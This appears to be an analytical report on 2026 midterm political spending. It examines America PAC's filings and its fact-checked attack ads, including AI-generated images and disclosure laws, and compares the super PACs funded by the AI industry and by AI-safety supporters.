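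Canvassing also dominated the group's work in 2024. Fortune (2025) found that in almost every House race it entered, the group spent most of its money on field operations. The exception was Alaska, where it paid for mail and digital ads but no in-person work. Alaska's Senate race was one of its targets in 2026, so the national split between channels may not apply to every state.

### What the Texas "oppose" money paid for

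PaidForPolitics breaks down America PAC's Texas spending by label, while AiSeek breaks down its national spending by purpose. Together, these breakdowns set limits on how much of the money spent against Talarico could have gone to digital ads.

America PAC had spent $8.8 million on digital media and texting in all its races by about mid-October. Even if all of that went to ads against Talarico, the group would have needed to buy another $12 million of digital ads in Texas afterward for them to make up half of the $41.4 million total. It had enough cash but little time. PaidForPolitics counts only $12.7 million of spending by all groups on both sides in the last 14 days, so America PAC would have had to spend most of the extra $12 million within a week or two in the second half of October.

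Canvassing and printed material more likely made up most of the money labeled as opposing Talarico. Canvassing could account for a large part of it, because America PAC has attributed door-knocking to individual candidates before. Fortune worked out how much of the group's 2024 spending in each House race went to field operations. If America PAC also attributed canvassing to candidates in 2026, and half of its Texas spending was for canvassing, at least $17.7 million of that canvassing carried the "oppose" label, because the group labeled only $5.9 million of its Texas spending as support.

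Alternatively, America PAC may have treated most of its canvassers' pay as an operating cost, which carries no label. Printed material would then have to account for most of the Texas total. That would mean a very large mail campaign, but the $69 million of other spending could include one. Under both readings, digital ads were probably the smaller part of the spending against Talarico. The seven-to-one ratio therefore does not compare negative with positive advertising as most people would understand the term.

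### Vendors and the October 5 filing

America PAC's October 5 filing lists both of its main types of advertising, print and digital. The filing has 46 pages, with space for two entries on each. The first eight entries, all for House candidates, total $149,182. Seven are payments for printing to Caliber Contact, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia, and the eighth is a payment for digital media to IMGE LLC, a firm in Washington.

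America PAC's payment to IMGE for the ad naming Matt Dunlap is dated October 5, when the running total for Maine's second district was $339,482.06. The entry shows who received the money, what kind of advertising it bought and which candidate it concerned, but not what the ad looked like or who saw it.

The printing entries are less clear because America PAC describes them in two ways. It lists the two largest payments, of $28,001.36 each for David Valadao in California, as "printing/postage", and the other five, including a third for Valadao, as just "printing". Posted mail therefore makes up about half of the $107,978 paid to Caliber Contact. The rest may be leaflets or door hangers for canvassers to hand out, which would make it a canvassing cost rather than a mail cost.

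The first filing is uncertain in the same way. The Washington Examiner read the filing's entries as mail advertising, but none of them mentions postage. Reuters' broader reading, which includes material for canvassers, is therefore safer.

In that filing, America PAC reported printing for the Texas race in the second half of August as two expenses of about $123,800 each, one supporting Paxton and the other opposing Talarico. This brought its total for the race to $247,595. Both entries probably came from one order. If so, half the cost of each leaflet counted as support and half as opposition, whatever the leaflet emphasized.

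Digital advertising first appeared in the Texas figures a few days later, as part of the $1.4 million in spending against Talarico that The Texas Tribune reported in early September. Around the same time, America PAC began a multimillion-dollar ad campaign about transgender issues in four competitive Senate races, according to The Advocate's *Elon Musk’s PAC makes transgender people its multi-million-dollar midterm target*. Spending in Texas thus began to shift from an even split to mostly attacks when the group added digital ads to its printed material, although digital ads alone probably cost too little to explain the final ratio.

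### The contrast with House races

America PAC spread its House money thinly and seems to have used more of it to support Republicans. The first eight entries in its October 5 report cover six districts, where its running totals ranged from $199,291.63 in Colorado's eighth to $353,607.53 in Arizona's first. The six totals add up to $1.8 million, less than the group had spent on the Texas Senate race by September 11. If all seven Senate races in Newsweek's analysis were among the 42 decided contests, America PAC spent at least $71.6 million on them and at most $15.1 million on about 35 other races. The group split its first printing costs in Texas between the two candidates, but it listed the House printing at the start of the October 5 report under Republicans only.

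### What the reports leave out

America PAC does not describe its audiences in its reports. Political Wire (2026), quoting an NBC News review of Meta's advertising data, reported in August that the group was targeting digital ads at specific lists of people in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire. The ads urged them to register to vote, and some reminded them that their state's race could decide control of the Senate.

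The first filing listed only printing and omitted these ads, even though it covered the same three states and the second half of the same month. This is probably because a request to register does not openly urge a vote for or against a named candidate, so its cost is not an independent expenditure. America PAC could therefore spend money on finding and registering likely Republicans in a Senate race without adding to its reported total for that race or to either side of the ratio.

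The reports are also vague about timing. Each entry gives the date the material first reached the public, but a digital ad may run for weeks afterward, and a stack of leaflets may last a canvassing team just as long. A large entry in early October could represent a burst of advertising or a month of steady work. The entries also don't show where in a state the group was active, so spending in Houston can't be distinguished from spending in rural West Texas.

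Shared costs are the largest omission. America PAC can divide a print order between races because each leaflet goes to a particular place. Two of the October 5 entries, for Thomas Feely and Juan Ciscomani in separate Arizona districts, are for $12,220.20 each, which suggests that the group either ordered the same quantity for both or divided a joint order equally. But voter databases, office staff and the software that assigns canvassers to streets serve every race at once, and the group can pay for them as operating costs without naming a candidate. Texas had the group's largest field campaign and probably used more of these shared resources than any other state, so the $47.3 million likely understates what America PAC spent there.

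## What the attack ads said, from ad archives and fact checks

In September, America PAC accused five Democratic Senate candidates of backing taxpayer-funded sex-change surgery for children. None of the votes or quotations it cited supports that charge. By the end of the campaign, the group was also warning voters about socialism, partly with AI-generated images, and telling people in Michigan that their neighbors would know if they hadn't voted. Many of the ads urged Republicans to turn out and made little attempt to win over anyone else.

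### What the archives record

FEC reports list an ad's cost and the candidate it names, but not its content. To find the content, researchers use two public archives and a commercial database. Meta keeps a searchable library of the political ads on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Each entry shows the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, and ranges for its cost and audience size. Google has a similar archive for political ads on its platforms, including YouTube.

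AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, covers more types of media. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group, uses AdImpact's data on broadcast and cable television, radio, satellite, streaming services and digital platforms, including X. The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates, so they won't exactly match the amounts in FEC filings.

Ad archives and fact checks do not include leaflets or what canvassers said at the door. Canvassing was America PAC's largest identified expense, so the ads that outsiders can check came from a small part of its budget. The archives also contain little about who saw the ads. The August registration ads that Political Wire described went to specific lists of people, but Meta does not publish the names on such lists.

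The Wesleyan researchers record the issues mentioned in television ads but not in digital or streaming ads, which made up 40% of ad spending on races for Congress and governor through August 9. A study of this kind would have missed America PAC's September ads, which ran online and on streaming platforms.

### The September ads on transgender issues

America PAC's first attack ads targeted Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Josh Turek in Iowa, James Talarico in Texas and Mary Peltola in Alaska. All of them were about transgender issues, according to The Advocate.

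*Elon Musk’s PAC Reignites Culture War Fight In Battleground Races* (Wheeler) describes two of the ads in detail. The 30-second ad against Brown shows distressed female athletes at a swimming pool and in locker rooms. Its narrator says Ohio "fired" Brown two years earlier for putting "the trans agenda ahead of Ohio's values" and accuses him of backing "taxpayer-funded sex changes on children". A 15-second ad against Talarico shows a transgender athlete dunking on women on a basketball court and ends with the line "Not fair. Not safe. Not Texas."

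The Advocate reported that the narrator of another ad claims Talarico "believes there are six genders". The ad against Turek accuses him of voting to spend tax dollars on sex-change surgery for children and to let "biological men" into girls' locker rooms and bathrooms.

Zapler calls these turnout ads, a description that fits the Brown ad best. Its narrator addresses people who have already rejected Brown once and tells them, "Make sure you vote this year." Wheeler's text of the short Talarico ad has no such line. Wheeler describes the strategy more broadly, as an attempt to revive an issue Trump used in 2024 to raise Republican turnout and attract independents. Neither reporter quotes America PAC on its aims, but turnout is the more likely main purpose, since the group plans to reach conservatives who usually skip midterms.

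Transgender issues had been much less prominent in other Republican Senate ads in 2026, according to AdImpact data cited by Zapler. In the Wesleyan Media Project's study of broadcast ads through August 2, immigration came up in 38% of pro-Republican airings in Senate races and policing in 36%. LGBTQ issues were not among the 15 most common topics, so they came up in fewer than 9% of airings, compared with 14% in House races.

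Other Republican groups emphasized the economy. MAGA Inc. opened its Texas campaign with an ad about Paxton's plans to double the child tax credit and help first-time homebuyers. By September, the cost of living and taxes were the most common subjects in congressional ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026).

Republican candidates also made these attacks. PBS's *Why Republicans are focusing on transgender issues in competitive 2026 campaigns* reports that Ashley Hinson's first ad after the Iowa primary claimed that Turek supported "sex changes for kids". Byron Donalds made a similar claim about an opponent in the Florida governor's race.

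The attack on Brown was also old. Republicans spent more than $77 million on ads about transgender issues between mid-July and late October 2024, according to Axios' *Senate GOP doubles down on anti-trans attack ads* (2024). The Senate Leadership Fund spent $32 million in Ohio alone, where it accused Brown of voting for "sex change surgery for kids". Brown's campaign called the attacks a "complete lie", but he lost the election.

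Republicans had reason to think the theme had worked in 2024, when Trump's campaign used it against Kamala Harris. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group that condemned America PAC's ads, cited its own poll taken after that election. In the poll, 64% of voters remembered seeing an anti-transgender ad, but only 4% named opposition to transgender health care or participation in sports as a reason for their vote. This is weak evidence about the ads' effect because people often misjudge what influenced them. Experiments can measure the effect better.

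America PAC spent only about $1 million on the September ads in five states between September 5 and 21, including more than $500,000 in Texas, according to *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026). The Advocate's headline, which called transgender people the group's "multi-million-dollar midterm target", suggests a larger sum. The Texas amount is just over 1% of what America PAC eventually reported spending against Talarico, so the ads that received the most press coverage show little about what most of the money labeled "oppose" paid for.

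### The claim about taxpayer-funded surgery

In a fact check for the newsletter Popular Information, Legum and colleagues examined ads against the four original targets and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan. Oligarch Watch, the newsletter's sister publication, republished it. Both publications are openly critical of Musk, but the fact check links to bills, amendments and legislative records, and to AdImpact's copies of some of the ads.

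**Talarico.** America PAC's Texas ads cited a March 2026 Fox News article that said Talarico had voted against a bill to ban sex-change surgery for children. He did vote against it, as a state representative in 2023. But the bill, Senate Bill 14, also banned other gender-related care for minors, and Talarico supported an amendment that would have limited the ban to surgery. America PAC added a claim about taxpayer funding, but the Fox article did not mention public money, and Texas already prohibited Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, from paying for sex-change surgery at any age.

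In September 2026, Talarico told Fox News that he opposed such surgery for minors. Asked whether he would support a nationwide ban, he replied, "Absolutely." He had supported the amendment three years earlier, which suggests he did not change his position for the election.

The evidence against Brown was a 2023 interview. The interviewer asked about a bill by then-Senator JD Vance that would have made it a felony to provide surgery or other gender-related care to transgender minors. Brown answered that children should make such decisions with "their parents, their families and their doctors". He said nothing about who should pay. Brown never had to vote on the bill, because it did not get out of committee.

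America PAC cited Turek's 2025 vote against House File 1049, a bill to fund Iowa's health and veterans departments. One provision barred state Medicaid money from paying for sex reassignment surgery for patients of any age. Iowa had already banned the surgery for minors, so defeating the bill would not have led the state to pay for such operations on children. In June, PolitiFact rated a similar claim by Hinson false, and Turek's campaign said he opposed such surgery for minors. America PAC ran its version about three months later.

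**El-Sayed.** The Michigan ad was the most heavily edited of the five, according to a summary of the fact check in Raw Story's *Elon Musk's massive Senate ad blitz caught doctoring quotes and twisting votes* (2026). America PAC spliced parts of an interview with Fox News host Jesse Watters so that El-Sayed seemed to tell parents to "move on" from their concerns about surgery. He was actually speaking to Watters, who had stopped discussing Michigan to press him on the subject, according to Out's *Jesse Watters wanted to debate trans kids’ bodies*. El-Sayed said the government should not tell people what health care to have, and added, "I'm not advocating anything."

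In Alaska, America PAC attacked Peltola over her 2024 vote on a support program for military families. The program does not provide medical procedures, so her vote could not have funded surgery.

The claim about public funding therefore fails for all five candidates. Legum and colleagues also write that none of them supports these surgeries for minors. The evidence is good for Talarico and Turek, who have stated their opposition directly or through their campaigns. It is weaker for Brown and El-Sayed, who both argued that such decisions belong to families and doctors, a position that would leave surgery legal without endorsing it. El-Sayed's campaign repeated that argument after the Watters interview, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed compares child transgender surgery to circumcision*.

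In July 2024, Peltola co-sponsored a House resolution condemning state laws that restricted abortion and gender-related care for minors, according to The Daily Wire's *Democrat Senate Candidate Condemns States That Protect Kids From Trans Procedures*. America PAC could have truthfully said that some of these Democrats opposed state or federal bans, but it claimed that they wanted the public to pay for gender-related surgery on children. Such surgery is extremely rare in the United States. A 2024 study by Harvard researchers found "little to no" use of it by transgender minors.

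The fact check deals mainly with surgery and does not settle the ads' other claims, including those about sports and locker rooms. The Advocate reported that all four Democratic campaigns targeted at the start of September disputed how the ads described their candidates' records. America PAC does not seem to have publicly defended the surgery claim. In November, it did not immediately respond to Ecarma's request for comment on its advertising.

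### Socialism, billionaires and the neighbors

Ecarma's election-day article in Oligarch Watch is the best account of the later ads. Ecarma accuses America PAC of disinformation and "bizarre psychological tricks", but also quotes many of the ads and links to some in Meta's archive.

By then, America PAC was mainly attacking El-Sayed as a socialist. In one AI-generated image, a Black football player in a communist-themed uniform runs toward an undefended end zone while a white player for team "America" relaxes in a recliner. The caption reads, in part, "the socialists are running up the score" while "we sit by". The image makes sense mainly as a rebuke to Republicans who were planning to stay home, and it gives undecided voters no information about El-Sayed's policies.

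Several other Michigan ads pressured viewers more directly. In one, the narrator says, "You haven't voted yet. We know," then warns that "your neighbors will know that you didn't vote to stop Abdul El-Sayed".

The first part of this message could have been true. Election officials record who has voted, and campaigns use these records to stop contacting people who have cast a ballot. America PAC had already used lists of named people for its Michigan ads in August, so it may have shown these ads only to people who had not voted. Neighbors could also look up whether someone voted, though few would. How a person voted is secret, so the records would not have distinguished people who turned out for El-Sayed from those who turned out to stop him. Political scientists have tested, mostly with letters, whether similar messages raise turnout.

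America PAC used a different threat in Pennsylvania. In one ad, a narrator warns people who love their neighborhood that they "might not recognize it anymore" if they stay home. Pictures of a small town give way to dark footage of Black men in hoodies and a protester in a Palestinian keffiyeh. Ecarma writes that the ad seems to borrow from a racist narrative that Musk favors. America PAC made this ad without AI.

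In Alaska, the group claimed that Peltola "works for liberal billionaires. Not Alaska." Ecarma points out that a billionaire paid for the ad. That makes the attack hypocritical, but it doesn't show whether wealthy liberals influenced Peltola. Claims like this are harder to check than the September ones because they don't cite a particular vote or quotation.

Ecarma's article links to Meta's archive for the Michigan ad about neighbors, the Pennsylvania neighborhood ad and an AI-generated ad about a House candidate in Colorado. It has no such link for the football image or the ad about billionaires, so readers have to rely more on Ecarma's account of those two.

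Some conservatives also disliked the group's turnout advertising. *Elon Musk's PAC Misses the Mark With Its Get Out the Vote PSA* (Brett T., 2026), published on the conservative site Twitchy, reported a backlash against one of its ads in October.

### AI-generated material and its disclosures

The clearest examples of AI-generated ads with disclosures come from House races. In Colorado, America PAC showed the Democrat Manny Rutinel holding a sign that called him a "Radical", next to a scowling Bernie Sanders and a hammer and sickle. In Pennsylvania, it ran identical ads against the Democrats Bob Brooks and Janelle Stelson, using AI-generated video of looted shops and piles of garbage to show what it said would happen if voters "let a socialist America become a reality". The ads also warned of "open borders", although Brooks had promised in his platform to "Secure the border".

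A notice in small print on the Colorado ad discloses editing and warns that what the image shows "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The notice closely follows the wording that a 2024 Colorado law prescribes for AI-generated depictions of candidates. Ecarma takes such notices as an admission that America PAC intended to deceive voters, but the group was more likely following the law, so the notice is not evidence of its intent. The image may still have misled people who missed the small print.

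The Pennsylvania videos carried a shorter notice, "Generated with synthetic media", possibly in response to platform rules. Google requires a clear notice on election ads that contain realistic but synthetic people or events, which would cover footage of a ruined Pennsylvania. In 2024, Meta also required advertisers to disclose AI use in ads about politics or social issues, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

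Since 2024, Michigan law has required a disclosure on political ads made entirely or substantially with AI. Ecarma does not mention a disclosure on the football image, but the image may have had one, so this is not good evidence that America PAC broke the law.

No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI in political ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclosed it voluntarily, and Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they won Congress. The rules varied by state, and this "patchwork", as Franz and Ridout (2026) call it in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, allowed many ads to run without an AI notice.

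The Wesleyan Media Project, which Franz and Ridout help direct, has the most systematic count of political ads made or enhanced with AI. It had found 33 by May and at least 164 by September 4, backed by just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of them. By late October the number had passed 200, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

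Of the 164 ads, 69% had no AI disclaimer. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers found some ads by searching for disclaimers and would have missed many convincing ads without them. America PAC included disclaimers in ads in both Colorado and Pennsylvania, so in those ads at least, it disclosed more than most sponsors of AI-generated political ads did.

Other groups also used AI for more personal attacks. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an ad by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, in which an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The ad had millions of views by June, months before America PAC began its own ads against Talarico on the same subject.

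Ecarma argues that AI helped America PAC reach dozens of races because it is faster and cheaper than hiring designers and film crews. That is plausible for small House races, where the group could reuse a video by changing the name. But AI would not have saved much money overall, because digital advertising was a small part of the group's budget and production is only part of the cost of a digital ad. Ecarma does not identify the software America PAC used, so the ads are not evidence that the campaign used Musk's own AI products.

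AI disclosure laws also generally do not cover older methods of deception, such as cutting and rearranging genuine footage. America PAC used this method to change the meaning of El-Sayed's interview with Watters.

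## How the AI-policy super PACs spent their money

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs created to influence AI law spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. America PAC alone spent $86.7 million in decided races. It backed Republicans, mostly by attacking Democrats in close Senate races. The two largest AI super PAC networks supported candidates of both parties, mainly in House primaries and safe seats. The only candidate they spent heavily to defeat was a Democrat running against other Democrats.

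The AI groups also had less money than America PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. Musk alone gave America PAC about $237 million, after a refund. The $180 million seems to include $40 million from Anthropic, which barred the use of its money for elections, so the sum available for elections was probably smaller still.

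### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and is the largest of the AI networks. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI; the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By the end of March, the two founders had given $25 million each and the Brockmans $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

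The network wants a single national framework for AI that would override state laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the network aims to fight policies it believes would hold back innovation, help China pull ahead in AI or slow the spread of AI's benefits, and to oppose people who support such policies. AI companies argue that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

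Leading the Future mostly funds other committees. It has given about $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, Building the Future, promotes data centers and began running ads only in mid-October. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

Published totals for the network's fundraising differ. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, puts the total at $125 million. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had paid out only about $52 million, and the whole network reported $34 million in cash. These add up to $86 million, close to the $80.8 million reported by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology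 industry's political spending. The $125 million therefore probably includes pledges.

Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the network. Think Big spent $18.8 million of that, and the two Republican-facing committees together spent about the same, so the split between the parties was nearly even. However, $8.2 million of Think Big's spending went to attacking one Democrat. Excluding him, the network spent at most $10.6 million on Democrats, compared with about $18.8 million on Republicans.

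### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's money

Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, was set up months later to counter Leading the Future and has a similar structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, supports Republicans. A third committee, Public First PAC, works with both parties.

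Most of the three super PACs' money comes from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Koltai found that it had given them $24.3 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in July that both gifts are restricted to public education and policy work and may not be used to help or hurt any candidate for public office at any level of government.

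Anthropic did not mention the restriction when it announced the first gift, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First by making it look able to compete with its richer rival.

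The gifts can still affect elections despite the restriction. A nonprofit of this type may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. Money spent on education therefore lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections.

Some educational ads also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards, but did not tell them how to vote. America PAC did not include its voter registration ads in its reported election spending for a similar reason.

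Public First Action had enough money from donors other than Anthropic to fund its super PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors had provided at least $60 million, more than twice what the super PACs received from the nonprofit.

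Public First spent almost all of its money supporting candidates rather than opposing them. An earlier tally by Citation Needed shows $15.6 million supporting Democrats, $4.7 million supporting Republicans and $98,000 opposing candidates. The apparent tilt toward Democrats comes from one House primary in New York.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-authored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat him, and Public First defended him.

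Sledge analyzed FEC records for The Intercept and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores, a candidate for a single House seat. Transformer's *Think Big* tracker page puts the attacks at $8.16 million, which leaves about $13.1 million in support from Public First. Stan puts the support higher, at about $15 million.

Think Big's attack was under way about four months before the vote. Its FEC report of February 14 lists two payments for digital advertising, of $113,611.11 and $11,111.11, which brought its total for the race to $1,217,293.68. The group spent roughly $7 million more between then and June.

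Both payments in the filing went to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Think Big has paid Lantern $21.3 million for a wide range of services, and American Mission has paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million. Both companies are new Delaware corporations. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC in May, which accuses the two super PACs of using shell companies to hide whom they really pay. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. As of late October, the FEC did not have enough commissioners to act on the complaint.

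America PAC's October 5 report is somewhat more informative than Think Big's because it lists separate firms for printing and digital ads, while Think Big's lists one intermediary for both production and advertising.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The result is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Public First spent considerably more supporting Bores than Think Big spent opposing him. Leading the Future's victory was also incomplete, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The group may still have wanted to warn other legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attacks. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent political issue.

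The district is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect chose its next representative and did not affect control of the House. A group trying to elect a Republican majority would have had little reason to spend money there. The attacks made sense for a group trying to stop AI regulation, because the Democrat they targeted had written an AI law and might soon write others in Congress.

The case also shows that the oppose-to-support ratio doesn't indicate who benefits from an attack. Think Big's $8.16 million was labeled "oppose" and targeted a Democrat, as America PAC's attacks did, but it benefited other Democrats. Nearly all of Leading the Future's attacks had the same target, and it spent about 28 cents on attacks for every dollar of support if its $37.6 million total included no attacks on anyone else.

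### Safe seats in the general election

As of October 26, the AI networks had spent $8.5 million on general-election races, about a sixth of what they had spent on primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million of that and Public First $1.1 million.

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He identified contested races by comparing the FEC records with independent race ratings. Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis names the analytics site FiftyPlusOne as the source of the ratings for Leading the Future's races but does not give the cutoff between contested and safe. The 5% excludes close primaries, although most of the networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt.

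The 5% that went to contested races is a share of the two networks' total spending of $59.2 million, including the primaries, so it comes to about $3 million. Those races received roughly a third of general-election spending, which makes the networks' avoidance of close contests look less extreme. But America PAC spent at least $71.6 million on seven Senate tossups, more than 20 times the networks' $3 million.

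Based on these figures, Public First had spent an estimated $24 million by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of its $37.6 million on the general election and the other $27.6 million on primaries, so Public First must have spent about $23 million of the $50.7 million.

Leading the Future did almost all of its competitive spending in the fall for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Building the Future spent its entire $2.51 million on her, according to Transformer's tracker. Stan puts the network's total for Graham at $4.8 million, or 13% of its independent expenditures. South Carolina was not among the states in America PAC's first filing or among Newsweek's seven tossups.

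Observers who spoke to The Intercept thought the networks had retreated because of public anger about AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, commissioned the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

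Safe seats also suit a group with one policy goal. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the networks may simply want "a few friends in Congress" who can block regulation. A modest sum spent on a candidate who is certain to win can earn the goodwill of a reliable friend, but it would hardly register in a Senate race like Texas or Ohio. This helps explain why the networks chose safe seats, but the backlash is a more natural explanation for the drop in spending.

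### Ads that rarely mention AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates, using Google's archive of political ads and FEC records of transfers between committees. This method links ads run under different names to the same funder. It covers only online video, not mail or other kinds of advertising.

Koltai found that the AI-funded ads often did not mention AI. Their messages depended on which party's voters they targeted. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who "fought back against MAGA". American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both committees.

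Public First's network also supported candidates from both parties. In Texas, Defending Our Values ran ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy ran ads for the Democrat Colin Allred. The network's messages supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience. The super PACs' ads generally did not mention AI, but some did. For example, Public First supported Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race with ads about his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

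An AI-policy super PAC has good reason to campaign on issues other than AI, because many voters in both parties distrust AI and a candidate's position on Trump is more likely to matter in a party primary. The donors do not need voters to care about AI policy, as long as the winner knows who helped and what they want.

A group's choice of candidates is better evidence of its aims than the text of its ads. Leading the Future exists to influence AI policy, yet many of its ads do not mention the subject. America PAC's ads attacked Democrats over transgender issues and socialism instead of AI, but that is weak evidence that Musk had no interest in AI policy.

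### Tomorrow Together in Ohio and Kansas

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC, comes closest to America PAC's Senate campaign. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Bernie Sanders, launched it in September. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) names the founders but not the donors. The group wants stricter AI rules and, unlike the other two, is not an AI-industry group.

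The Democratic PAC that supports AI regulation began with $4 million in ads against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden, Juan Ciscomani, Rob Bresnahan and Tom Barrett. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the PAC added $2.5 million in late October against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Senate races therefore made up 38% of the $6.5 million the group announced.

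Both senators were defending seats that Newsweek rated as tossups. America PAC was on Husted's side in Ohio, so it and Tomorrow Together were direct opponents there. Both groups tried to change the Senate majority by attacking the other party's candidates. Tomorrow Together's entire Senate campaign cost about 6% of what America PAC spent against Talarico in Texas.

Unlike the industry's networks, Tomorrow Together focused its advertising on AI. Some of its House ads warned that chatbots could groom and manipulate children, while others linked the Republicans to job losses, data centers and "the end of the world." The ads cited a May 2025 vote for a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on state AI regulation. All four Republicans voted for the bill, although the ban was one provision in a much larger package.

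The same attack would not have worked against Husted and Marshall, who both voted to remove the ban. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*).

Flaherty called the House campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy." In the group's own polls, Democrats had a 7-to-10-point advantage in the four districts on holding AI executives accountable. That advantage explains why a Democratic group would run ads about AI, but a poll cannot establish that the ads changed votes.

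### The groups' record in November

Leading the Future lost its largest general-election bet when the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom the network had supported with $509,000 in her House primary, also lost. Stan reports that the network had just over $20 million left after the election.

Public First had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists a win in Colorado's 8th district, where the network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans. America PAC had attacked the winner, Democrat Manny Rutinel, with an AI-generated image. In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary, but he lost in November. Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts, whom it had supported with $263,000 in his primary, won.

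Another AI group did spend a little in America PAC's main Senate states. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, and $171,000 in Iowa. It also bought an ad in Kansas. The Republicans lost all four races.

Tomorrow Together was on the winning side in both of its Senate races, as Sherrod Brown beat Husted and Adam Hamilton beat Marshall. Republicans generally did badly in close races, so a group that only attacked Republicans was likely to do well regardless of what was in its ads. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but by Fortune's tally, cited by Stan, most Republicans supported by either AI camp in the closest races had lost.

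Overall win rates are a poor measure of these groups' success because so much of their money went to likely winners. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Combined totals for crypto and AI also make the AI networks look less cautious in the fall than they were, because the totals include $64 million that crypto groups spent on the Ohio Senate race, nearly as much as all AI super PACs spent in the whole cycle.

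### Party control against a single policy

The table compares independent expenditures where possible. Public First's total is an estimate through late October, and Tomorrow Together's figures are the amounts it announced.

| | America PAC | Leading the Future | Public First | Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Elon Musk | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Public First Action, whose donors are mostly undisclosed; Dario Amodei | not named at its launch |
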